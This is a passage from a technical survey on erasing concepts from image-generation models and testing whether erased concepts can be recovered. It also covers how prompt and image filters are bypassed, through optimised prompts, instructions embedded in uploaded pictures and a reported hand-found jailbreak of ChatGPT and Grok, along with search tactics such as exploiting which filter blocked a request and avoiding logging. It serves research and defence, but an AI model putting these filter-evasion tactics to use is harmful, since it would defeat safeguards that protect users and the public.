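Textual inversion is also fairly good evidence that the model still holds the concept. A learned word consists of 768 numbers, which take up 1.5 kilobytes at 16 bits each, enough to store a crude thumbnail. But the same word works with many different initial noises and gives a different church each time, which a stored thumbnail would not do.

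The initial noise, by contrast, consists of 16,384 numbers and takes up 32 kilobytes, the same as the latent of the finished picture. So an optimised noise could encode the whole picture of the church, and it usually yields only one picture. Whether the noise shows anything about the model depends on how the tester found it and what it looks like.

### Working back from a picture to its noise

Inversion starts with a picture and computes an initial noise from which the generator reproduces it. People mostly use it to edit real photographs. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the task is to run every denoising step backwards. Solving the DDIM step for the noisier latent gives

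$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

$$a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}},\qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}-a_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$$

The tester encodes a photograph of a church as $z_0$ and uses this formula to compute $z_1$, then $z_2$, and so on up to $z_T$. But $z_t$ appears on both sides of the formula, because computing it requires the network's prediction for $z_t$ itself.

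Standard inversion avoids the circle with an approximation. It uses the prediction for the latent it already has:

$$z_t \approx a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,c)$$

Neighbouring latents are similar, so the error in one step is small. But each step starts from the previous step's slightly wrong result, so after 50 steps the noise may produce a blurred or altered church.

More accurate methods correct each step before moving on. The simplest one puts the approximate $z_t$ into the exact formula, takes the result as a better estimate, and repeats. If the formula returns the same $z_t$ that went in, that value is a fixed point and the step is exact.

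With very small steps, the sampler follows smooth paths that never meet, so every latent has exactly one starting noise, whatever the network has learned. Even a model trained without any images of churches therefore has a starting noise for any given photograph of one. Finding it is evidence that the model still holds an erased concept only if random sampling could plausibly have produced that noise.

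### Nine erasure methods and six concepts

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model could reproduce a picture of a concept erased from it, and how likely the required noise was. They reasoned that if the concept were gone, no likely noise should give a high-quality picture of it. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but not every method on every concept. To find the noise, they inverted each picture in 50 steps, with five rounds of correction at each step, using the picture's caption as the prompt.

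The measure of reconstruction quality was peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two pictures differ less. The average for churches was 28.7 decibels, which means that colour values were typically off by about 9 steps on the 256-step scale.

To judge the noise, they computed the negative logarithm of its probability under a standard normal distribution. They did this for pictures of the erased concept ($E$), for a reference set of ordinary photographs without it ($R$), and for genuine random noise ($N$). They then compared the three sets of values using the earth mover's distance, the amount of work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Their relative distance is

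$$d = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,N)}$$

If erasure had made the concept unlikely, $d$ should be well above 1 and well above its value for the unedited model. The second comparison is fairer because some kinds of picture need noise that is less typical even before erasure.

| Concept | PSNR, unedited | PSNR, erased models | Relative distance, unedited | Relative distance, erased models |
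|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.33–32.50 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.61 | 27.27–27.61 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |
| Nudity | 34.21 | 34.05–34.32 | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |

Erasure hardly changed either measure. A classifier recognised a church in 96% of the reconstructions from each model, edited or not. Rusanovsky and colleagues concluded that the models retained the erased concepts.

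The reconstruction scores are almost too similar to support that conclusion. All seven models with tench erased scored 31.41, and so did the unedited model. If the quality of the copy depended on how a model represents fish, such different edits should have changed it at least slightly. More likely, most of the remaining error comes from compressing the picture into a latent and decoding it again, which happens in a part of the generator that these methods do not change. This would also explain why pictures with fine texture, such as brickwork and brushstrokes, had lower scores.

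The relative distance can also be misleading, because it is a ratio. After EraseDiff's edit, the distance from random noise had grown more than fivefold for pictures with nudity and almost fourteenfold for the reference photographs, so the edit had evidently disturbed the whole model. Yet EraseDiff's relative distance for nudity was only 0.54, which on its own suggests that the erasure had failed completely.

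Rusanovsky and colleagues also found many different noises for the same picture. They started from ten unrelated photographs, adjusted the latent of each until the decoder turned it into the target picture, and then inverted the adjusted latents to find their starting noises. For churches, the noises had an average cosine distance of 0.62, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. A classifier still recognised a church in 86% to 94% of the pictures made from them. Each latent could still have only one starting noise, because the decoder can turn many different latents into nearly the same picture. The researchers took the large number of noises as a sign that complete erasure may be intractable. But this number seems to come mainly from the decoder, and the unedited model had just as many, so it is weak evidence about what the denoiser retains.

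### Noise of the right length can still contain a picture

There is a more basic objection to using likelihood. For a noise $z$ of $k$ independent standard normal numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every $z$, so the result depends only on the length $\lVert z\rVert$, which rescaling can easily change. The latent of a church photograph, rescaled to a length of 128, would be as likely as typical random noise but would still contain the church.

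Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them, and inverted the shuffled picture on a model with churches erased. They then regenerated the picture and put the patches back in order. CLIP's similarity score for the word "church" was only 10% lower than for the original, although a classifier's confidence that it showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The researchers acknowledged that inversion might seem too powerful, since a model can partly reproduce even a picture that it would never normally generate.

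They were reassured that the jumble scored worse. Its PSNR was only 15 decibels, which means a typical error of 45 colour steps, and its negative log-likelihood was 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. By the formula above, the two noises had lengths of about 132.9 and 126.4, which makes the jumble's noise about seven standard deviations too long. Length can therefore reveal some implausible noise. But this was a single example, and a shuffled picture differs much more from a model's training images than an ordinary church would, even if those images included no churches.

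### An untrained network also recovers the target

In *TINA*, Xiang and colleagues inverted pictures with an empty prompt. They argued that erasure mostly cuts the link between words and pictures, so an attack that uses no words should avoid it. Standard inversion is especially inaccurate without a prompt, so they corrected each step by using gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\rVert^2$$

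They did this 25 times at each of 50 steps, then gave the resulting noise to the same erased model, again with an empty prompt. Against ESD with tench erased, the attack succeeded for 70% of pictures, compared with 46% when it used too few corrections and 30% for standard inversion with the prompt "tench".

The attack's success is not very surprising. ESD trains the model to change its prediction for the concept's name, and little in that training requires the prediction for an empty prompt to change. The attack therefore tests behaviour that the erasure was hardly meant to affect.

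Five months later, the same team reported a serious problem with the method in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They ran the original attack on an untrained denoiser with random weights, and it "recovered" Van Gogh's style for 60% of the target pictures and Taylor Swift's face for 88%. The attack's success rate for Van Gogh on eight erased models had been between 44% and 80%, so those earlier results could not show that the models still held his style.

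A simple case explains how this can happen. Suppose a network always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then only multiplies the latent by $a_t$, which is less than 1, and the final noise is

$$z_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}\;z_0$$

If the network predicts exactly zero, the result is a faint copy of the picture, and generation undoes the same scaling and returns the original exactly. A network with random weights does not predict exactly zero, but it probably comes close enough for much of the picture to survive.

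A faint copy has an abnormally small length, and that is what *TINA+* checks. If someone adds the normal amount of random noise to a latent $z_0$ of $D$ numbers, the squared length at step $t$ has the mean and variance

$$m_t=\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\alpha_t)D$$

$$v_t=2(1-\alpha_t)^2D+4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2$$

Xiang and colleagues call the squared length the latent's energy. They measure how many standard deviations it lies from the mean,

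$$r_t=\frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

and add a penalty to the search when $r_t$ falls below −10. They also skip the first tenth of the inversion, where the steps are least reliable, by adding ordinary random noise to the picture instead.

The table gives success rates in percent before and after these changes, with UnlearnDiffAtk's prompt search for comparison. STEREO is an erasure method that trains against adversarial prompts.

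| Model and target | UnlearnDiffAtk | *TINA* | *TINA+* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, tench | 46 | 70 | 64 |
| STEREO, tench | 2 | 72 | 66 |
| ESD, Van Gogh | 32 | 70 | 60 |
| STEREO, Van Gogh | 0 | 44 | 46 |
| Untrained network, Van Gogh | | 60 | 0 |
| Untrained network, Taylor Swift | | 88 | 0 |

The false successes disappeared, while the rates for erased models changed by at most ten percentage points in these cases. For churches, the new attack succeeded for 89.5% of pictures on average across eight erasure methods. After ESD had erased parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based generator, the attack also recovered them in 42 of 50 attempts.

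### What the energy check leaves open

The new results are better evidence than the old ones because the same search now fails on an untrained network and usually succeeds on an erased one. The erased model's training must therefore contribute something, but this could be knowledge of churches or only a general ability to handle pictures.

The energy check cannot resolve this because it is another test of the noise's length, and a lenient one. At the last step, it penalises noise only when the length falls below about 121, roughly ten standard deviations under the normal 128. It does not penalise noise that is too long.

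Even a much stricter test of length could be passed without any knowledge of the target. Imagine a denoiser that has learned only one fact about pictures, the typical size $s$ of the numbers in a latent. Its best guess at the noise is a multiple of the latent it receives:

$$\epsilon(z_t,t)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t s^2+1-\alpha_t}\;z_t$$

With very small steps, inversion on this denoiser turns the picture's latent $z_0$ into

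$$z_T=\frac{z_0}{s}$$

(taking $\alpha_T$ as zero). This is the picture itself, rescaled to the length of random noise. For a latent of typical size, the energy equals $m_t$ at every step, so $r_t$ is zero and the penalty never applies. Generation then returns the picture. This denoiser would "recover" churches, tench and Taylor Swift equally well without having learned about any of them.

The example shows that noise can pass the energy check and still contain the picture, although a real erased model, unlike this denoiser, has learned a great deal about pictures. A test of structure would be more informative. Hwang and Sung's frequency test, for example, would flag a rescaled photograph because its strength lies mostly in broad shapes.

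Xiang and colleagues projected the noises for four erased objects onto a two-dimensional map and found little grouping by object, but the erased model's internal activations formed a clear cluster for each object. This fits their view that ordinary-looking noise brings out hidden knowledge. But pictures of different churches can differ greatly in their individual values, so noises containing faint pictures of churches might not form a group on such a map either. And a network that handles images well may well respond differently to fish and parachutes even if it could not draw them unaided.

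The target pictures matter too, because the team generated them with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, the common ancestor of the erased models. A model trained on ordinary images without churches might reproduce them almost as well, or it might fail. Without that comparison, *TINA+* only partly restores the third premise, since it excludes faint copies of the target but not every way the noise could carry the picture. Xiang and colleagues now describe their results as "stronger evidence", which is more reasonable than the earlier claim of proof.

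### Avoiding a concept and removing it

Erasure can be partial. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance from removal. If the erased concept is churches, avoidance means that the model is guided away from generating them when the prompt contains the word "church", but could still generate them from other inputs. Removal means that images of churches become unlikely whatever the input.

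They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painters' styles. Two of the methods try to remove the concept directly. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the denoiser worse at generating pictures of the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

The researchers tried prompts, learned words and several ways of disturbing generation. In one of these disturbances, the unedited model drew the first 5 of 50 steps and the erased model completed the picture. In another, they added extra random noise at every step, which might divert the model from the path it had learned for avoiding the concept. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the rate for objects the researchers had not erased. The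 unedited model scored 78% on the same set of objects.

| Erasure method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Extra noise | Completing a picture | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
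| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

UCE is a clear case of avoidance. Its erasure looks nearly complete with plain prompts, but with a learned word vector, the edited model draws the erased objects almost as often as the unedited model does. A single vector cannot contain such varied pictures, so the edited model must still hold most of what it needs to draw them. Testing erasure with one attack is not enough, since RECE resists UnlearnDiffAtk quite well but textual inversion very poorly.

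The methods that come closer to removing a concept also make the model worse at drawing everything else. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised only 52.2% of unrelated objects in the model's images. Part of the resistance may therefore come from general damage, since a model that draws badly will also draw churches badly under attack. But damage cannot explain all of it, because textual inversion recovered only 0.6% of the erased objects from the same model, far below the 52.2% for unrelated ones.

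Some tests that disturb generation supply more of the erased concept than others. A picture that the unedited model has started may already contain the outline of a church, so completing it is weaker evidence that a model still holds the concept than responding to a word. When the unedited model ran the first ten steps instead of the first five, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. Lu and colleagues also masked the centre of a finished picture and had each model fill it in. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the results, but the mask covered only 19% of the picture, so the classifier could often have relied on the rest.

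Adding noise gives the model no information about the target, so it is the cleanest test in this respect. However, the researchers made 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. UCE still produced the concept for 4.4% of plain prompts, and at that rate 24 independent tries could succeed at least once up to 66% of the time. UCE's 21.9% result may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the noise. But the test sometimes recovered a church from models on which both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed, so those failures did not prove that the concept had been removed.

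Lu and colleagues also compared the pictures that each model made as the erasure edit grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the prompt for the erased concept tended to produce one consistent replacement, as if it still guided the model towards that concept but the model could generate only the closest one remaining. With ESD, the replacements varied much more. The researchers treat avoidance and removal as tendencies because task vectors and STEREO resembled removal in some tests but not in others.

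The evidence conflicts most for STEREO. Textual inversion recovered its erased objects only 6.3% of the time, yet *TINA+* recovered churches from it 78% of the time. *TINA+* may be recovering knowledge that words can no longer reach, or its inversion may be supplying much of the picture itself. The experiments so far do not distinguish between these explanations, so both results are weaker evidence than they first appear.

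### Restoring features inside the network

Another way to look for an erased concept is to change the model's internal activations during generation. This addresses the same question as input optimisation but is a different method, because no user of the ordinary generator could enter such a change. Shi, Wei and colleagues published an audit of this kind, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, in November 2026, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations in one layer as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur.

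To audit the erasure of cats, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in one word, such as "cat" and "dog". They trained sparse autoencoders on the unedited model and looked for features that responded to "cat" in that model but much less after erasure. They selected ten such features at each of three places in the network. They then generated images with the erased model, adding a fixed combination of these features at every step, with strengths taken from the unedited model. As a control, they added randomly chosen features at the same strengths.

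The researchers applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough usable test cases. They counted a concept as recovered if the success rate was at least 20 percentage points above the control's, which happened in 40 of the 67. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, while artistic styles, characters and logos returned in only 14 of 39. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 76% of pictures, compared with none for random features.

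The total of 40 is somewhat generous because it counts a success under either of the researchers' two rules for choosing places in the network. The separate totals were 22 and 37. The researchers had also adjusted parts of the method after seeing test results. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new scenes for cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 pictures. It found none in the control, but the difference was still below the researchers' own 20-point margin. In a separate check, three people found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. Some of the other pictures that the detector had counted as successes showed cat fur but no cat.

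The added features are the same for every prompt and seed, so they cannot contain a particular picture. But they carry information about the target, because the researchers took them from a model that could still draw it. The features could even produce the concept when the prompt did not mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the erased model retains. At a minimum, the layers after the added features can still turn them into a cat. For cats under UCE, this fits well with Lu and colleagues' results, since an edit to the link between words and pictures would leave those layers mostly intact. A failure to recover Van Gogh's style is less informative, because a broader direction, the average difference between activations with and without the style, brought back some of the brushwork that the selected features had missed.

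### Holding a concept and being dangerous to deploy

A model can retain a concept without being particularly dangerous to release. *TINA+* needs the model's weights, full control over the initial noise, and a picture of the target, and the attacker gets a slightly worse copy of a picture they already had. Learned words are more worrying, because an attacker can use a few examples to make any number of new pictures. But customers of a closed service can't run either attack, and people with the weights can often fine-tune the concept back in instead.

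For a closed service, the failure rate with ordinary prompts matters more than any of these tests. A 4.4% failure rate means 44 failures in every thousand direct requests, without any attack. If a model reliably avoided a concept under every prompt its users could enter, it might be safe enough for such a service, even if a researcher with the weights could easily bring the concept back.

Retained knowledge is a more practical concern when a model's weights are open, because users control every input. It can also matter when nobody is likely to misuse it. Someone who has asked a developer to remove their likeness from a model may reasonably want it gone from the weights, and an artist may feel the same about a style. A developer who promises this has to remove the concept itself. Reliably avoiding the output is enough if the promise is only that a service will not show its customers a certain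 kind of picture.

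## Why filters miss optimised inputs

A closed service can keep its promise about what customers see without removing anything from the model if its filters stop the forbidden pictures. In documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI describes several layers of filtering. Classifiers check each request before it reaches the image system, and a separate reasoning model then checks any uploaded pictures and the finished image. In the September documentation for Images 2.5, OpenAI says it also uses this model to check the text sent to the image tool.

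A search against such a service has to satisfy the filters as well as find the target. Let $f_{\text{text}}$ and $f_{\text{image}}$ be the filters' scores for how unsafe a prompt or picture is, and $\tau_{\text{text}}$ and $\tau_{\text{image}}$ the thresholds above which they block it. Leaving out the noise, the search solves

$$\max_p\; s\big(G(p)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{\text{text}}(p)\le\tau_{\text{text}},\quad f_{\text{image}}\big(G(p)\big)\le\tau_{\text{image}}$$

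*SneakyPrompt* (2023) presented what it called the first automated framework for testing filters this way. It rewards prompts for passing the filter and for producing an image close to the intended one. Such a search can succeed wherever the filter allows content that the developer's policy prohibits.

### Text that the filter and the generator interpret differently

A prompt filter works only if it interprets text the same way the generator does. The simplest filters look for banned words, but the generator responds to the text's embedding. If a developer bans images of churches, many texts will still have embeddings that produce one, and some of those texts contain no word that anyone would think to ban. A trained classifier responds to meaning as well as spelling, but it usually has its own encoder, so it may block one text and allow another that the generator treats the same way.

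In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 6,432 prompts that ask for 14 kinds of prohibited content. They generated two pictures per prompt and counted a failure if at least one showed the prohibited content and got past the filter. The table gives the failure rates, in percent, when no attack was used.

| Filter | Explicit sexual content | Blood | Logos | Political figures | All 14 categories |
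|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| Banned words | 2.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Prompt classifier | 1.3 | 26.1 | 62.7 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 17.2 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 66.2 |
| Image classifier for broader harms (Q16) | 83.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 51.0 |
| All four | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 8.9 |

(For the prompt classifier, the study prints an overall rate of 17.0%, but its 14 category rates average 24.7%.)

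The list of banned words did best, but it had the advantage of being written for this benchmark, because existing lists missed too many of the benchmark's risks. When the researchers ran five published attacks, the list proved vulnerable to prompts made by optimising tokens. The prompt classifier caught many of those, because their embeddings still carried the forbidden meaning, but it was vulnerable to fluent prompts that a language model had written to express the content indirectly. Neither filter is better in general, because a word list checks the wording of a prompt, a classifier checks an estimate of its meaning, and an attacker can choose the kind of search to suit the filter.

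Optimised token strings are usually ungrammatical, and Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a grammar checker could detect them. That would not help against fluent prompts. Latent Guard offers a more direct remedy by building the filter on the generator's own text encoder. The filter and the generator then start from the same embedding, but the filter still has to learn from examples which embeddings the denoiser will turn into forbidden pictures.

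### Rules that the image classifier does not cover

An image filter checks the generated image, so the wording of the prompt should not matter. But the filter can enforce a policy only if its classifier covers everything the policy forbids. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what the first public Stable Diffusion's filter detected, and showed in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that it fell far short of this coverage.

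The filter used CLIP to turn each finished picture $x$ into an embedding $E(x)$ and compared it with 17 stored embeddings $c_i$, each standing for a sensitive concept. It blacked out the picture if, for any of them,

$$\cos\big(E(x),\,c_i\big) > \tau_i$$

The code contained the 17 embeddings and their thresholds $\tau_i$ but not the words behind them, so the researchers encoded a long list of candidate words and looked for matches. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual. The filter had no concept for violence or gore, and it let through the violent pictures that the researchers generated with plain, unoptimised prompts.

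The filter also made mistakes on the subject it did cover. It blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump at a swimming pool, but blocked none when the researchers changed only the person, presumably because of associations CLIP had learned in training. It could also miss sexual content in a small part of a picture, because a single embedding summarises the whole picture. Rando and colleagues suggested checking the parts of a picture separately. They also criticised the secrecy, because companies building on the model could not tell which other filters they needed. The developers replied that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content.

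Newer image classifiers still have gaps of this kind. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* results, the classifier for sexual content barely changed the failure rate for blood. Q16 cut that rate by almost three quarters but did little about explicit sexual content. Neither was designed to recognise logos. Such gaps probably also explain why adding an image filter to ESD stopped most of Ring-A-Bell's successes for nudity but few of those for violence.

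Filters also need to apply rules that vary between services. A medical site may allow nudity that a children's service must block. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters can follow a written policy when it changes. They paired 265 pictures with different policies to make 2,000 cases, and nearly every picture was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. Six specialised moderation models were right 47% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, while people were right 89% of the time. On a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model changes its verdict correctly for the same picture, the specialised models got between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100. Three general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google got between 18.8 and 50.6. The researchers' own filter got 72.1, so training on pairs of conflicting policies helps a good deal.

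The test used pictures near the boundaries of policies, so it provides little evidence about flagrant violations. But an input search can also target such borderline pictures, and there are more of them to find if a developer tightens a rule without retraining the classifier.

### Instructions inside an uploaded picture

Image editors take a picture as well as a text instruction. A filter that checks only the text therefore works only if the text reveals what the user wants. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this assumption without using any attacks. The study paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three asked the editor to make the picture safer, and three asked for something unsafe. The table gives the percentage of requests that each service blocked.

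| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe | Make it safer | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |

For Gemini and GPT, the outcome depended mostly on the text. The picture made almost no difference when the instruction was unsafe, and about three quarters of the unsafe pictures got through when the instruction was neutral. These services also refused a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

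Sexual content was an exception. Across all nine instructions, GPT blocked 85% of requests with unsafe sexual pictures and 40% of those with safe pictures from the same category. For hateful content, it blocked unsafe pictures slightly less often than safe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the long history of nudity detectors, so similar checks may be possible for other subjects once comparable detectors exist.

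The researchers acknowledge that allowing a neutral edit is not always a failure. Brightening a violent photograph, for example, adds no new violence. The results also come from smaller or older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, and may not apply to the companies' current services.

The assumption fails more seriously when the uploaded picture itself carries the instruction. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,054 such pictures in 15 risk categories. The requests got past the safeguards of four commercial image editors, with success rates of 70.3% for GPT Image 1.5, 80.9% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 94.1% for Seedream 4.5 and 97.5% for Qwen's online service.

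To isolate the effect of the picture, the researchers also made the requests from a fifth of the benchmark in words. Moving the instruction from the text to the picture raised the success rate from 46.8% to 71.7% for GPT Image 1.5 and from 48.8% to 84.4% for Nano Banana Pro. It made much less difference for the other two editors, which had already accepted around nine in ten of the written requests. These rates count requests that got past the safeguards. The share that produced a valid edit that an AI judge rated highly harmful was lower, at 52.0% for GPT Image 1.5 and 70.6% for Nano Banana Pro on the full benchmark.

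Hou and colleagues propose a defence that needs no further training. Some image editors already encode the request with a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. Before the edit begins, the defence prompts this model to assess whether the result would be safe by reasoning in text, where its safety training is strongest. The check adds little delay because the model can reuse most of the computation it has already done.

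On the open version of Qwen-Image-Edit, which had blocked nothing, the defence cut the attack's success rate to 66.9%, slightly below the rate for GPT Image 1.5. The success rate ranged from 8.1% in one category to 100% in another. In a separate test that included harmless requests, the defence detected 75% of the attacks, compared with about half when the model had to answer without reasoning. The defence was weakest on misleading or fabricated content, which a model often can't recognise without factual knowledge.

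### The ChatGPT case of June 2026

Filters can also fail without an automated search. In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, had found by hand an innocent-looking instruction that led ChatGPT to produce graphic violent and sexualised images. The instruction did not ask for such content, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* (2026). A filter checking the text for unsafe intent would have had little to detect. The images did show forbidden content, so any check OpenAI ran on them also failed. This may be partly because OpenAI's guidance permits extreme gore in some scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, and a classifier cannot easily judge the context from the image alone.

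Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and said it received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the instruction, but small changes got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard said further small changes still worked.

In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same approach worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Neither news report gives a success rate, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Repairing a filter one prompt at a time has limits, because if a person can find a working variation by hand, an automated search probably can too.

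### Why layers help less than multiplication suggests

Suppose that three filters let through 30%, 20% and 10% of unsafe requests. It is tempting to multiply:

$$0.3\times0.2\times0.1 = 0.006$$

This calculation assumes that the three filters fail independently, in which case only 0.6% of unsafe requests get past all of them. If the filters tend to miss the same requests, the combined miss rate can be as high as 10%. That is the miss rate of the strictest filter alone, so the other two would catch nothing that it misses.

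In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* results, the filters tended to miss the same failures. For blood, the failure rate was 67.6% without filters and 11.6% with the word list. The prompt classifier and Q16 each stopped more than half of the failures when used alone, so if the filters' misses had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 1.2%. The actual rate with all four filters was 11.2%. Nearly everything the word list missed also got past the others, perhaps because vaguely worded prompts tend to produce less blatant pictures. Applying the same calculation to each of the 14 categories gives an average of 2.3%, compared with an actual average of 8.9%.

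Those prompts were fixed in advance. A search is harder to filter because it chooses its requests according to what has already worked. A service returns a picture only if every filter allows it, so any picture the searcher can score has passed them all. The search then tries inputs similar to the one that succeeded, which are much more likely to pass than a fresh request. Even if the 0.6% is correct for ordinary unsafe requests, it describes only the chance of a first success.

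A service can make the search easier still by revealing which filter blocked a request. In an idealised case, the searcher could deal with one filter at a time without undoing earlier progress. The expected number of attempts would then be

$$\frac{1}{0.3}+\frac{1}{0.2}+\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 18$$

instead of the 167 needed to pass three independent filters at once. Real filters examine the same request, so a change that satisfies one may trip another. But the difference is a good reason for a service to give the same refusal message whichever filter was responsible.

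### What the search costs

Strict filters still make a black-box search harder, mainly by starving it of information. When a service blocks half of all requests, learning whether a request passed is worth one bit. When it lets through only 0.6%, the answer is nearly always the same, and a request yields on average

$$-0.006\log_2 0.006 - 0.994\log_2 0.994 \approx 0.05\text{ bits}$$

A blocked request also has no picture to score, so the searcher cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

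Money is a weaker obstacle, and it matters only once the filters are already very good. Yang and colleagues paid 1.1 cents per image for GPT and 3.9 cents for Gemini. If the service charges for blocked requests too, 167 attempts cost between $2 and $7 at those prices. If only one attempt in a million passed, the expected cost would be $11,000 to $39,000, which would deter most people.

Logging may be the more serious risk for an attacker. OpenAI's usage rules forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and its documentation for Images 2.5 mentions monitoring during and after use. Hundreds of similar blocked requests from one account are far more suspicious than any single prompt. An attacker can avoid most of this exposure by searching for prompts on an open model and sending the service only the finished ones, but these prompts succeed less often, as the earlier tests on Midjourney and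 DALL·E 3 showed.

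## How attack success is measured

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a rule-breaking image. Reported rates for DALL·E 3 range from 0% to 86%. The attacks differ in strength, but studies also differ in how they count attempts and decide whether an image breaks the rule.

### Counting attempts

Suppose a tester tries $N$ prompts and makes $k$ images from each. Let $x_{ij}$ be the $j$-th image from prompt $i$, let $J$ be the judge's score between 0 and 1, and let $t$ be the threshold at which an image counts as a violation. The success rate per image is

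$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[J(x_{ij})\ge t\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate per prompt counts a prompt as a success if any of its images reaches the threshold:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_j J(x_{ij})\ge t\big]$$

Say a developer has erased churches from a model, and a tester makes three images from each of 100 prompts. If 30 of the 300 images show a church, the rate per image is 10%. The rate per prompt could range from 10%, if ten prompts produced three church images each, to 30%, if thirty prompts produced one each.

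The success rate also depends on whether blocked requests are counted. If a service blocks 80 of 100 requests and 5 of the 20 images it returns show a church, the attack succeeded on 5% of all requests, or in 25% of the returned images.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of success rates fail because the rates measure different things. For example, one attack may have had 30 tries per prompt and the other only one. They liken such comparisons to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

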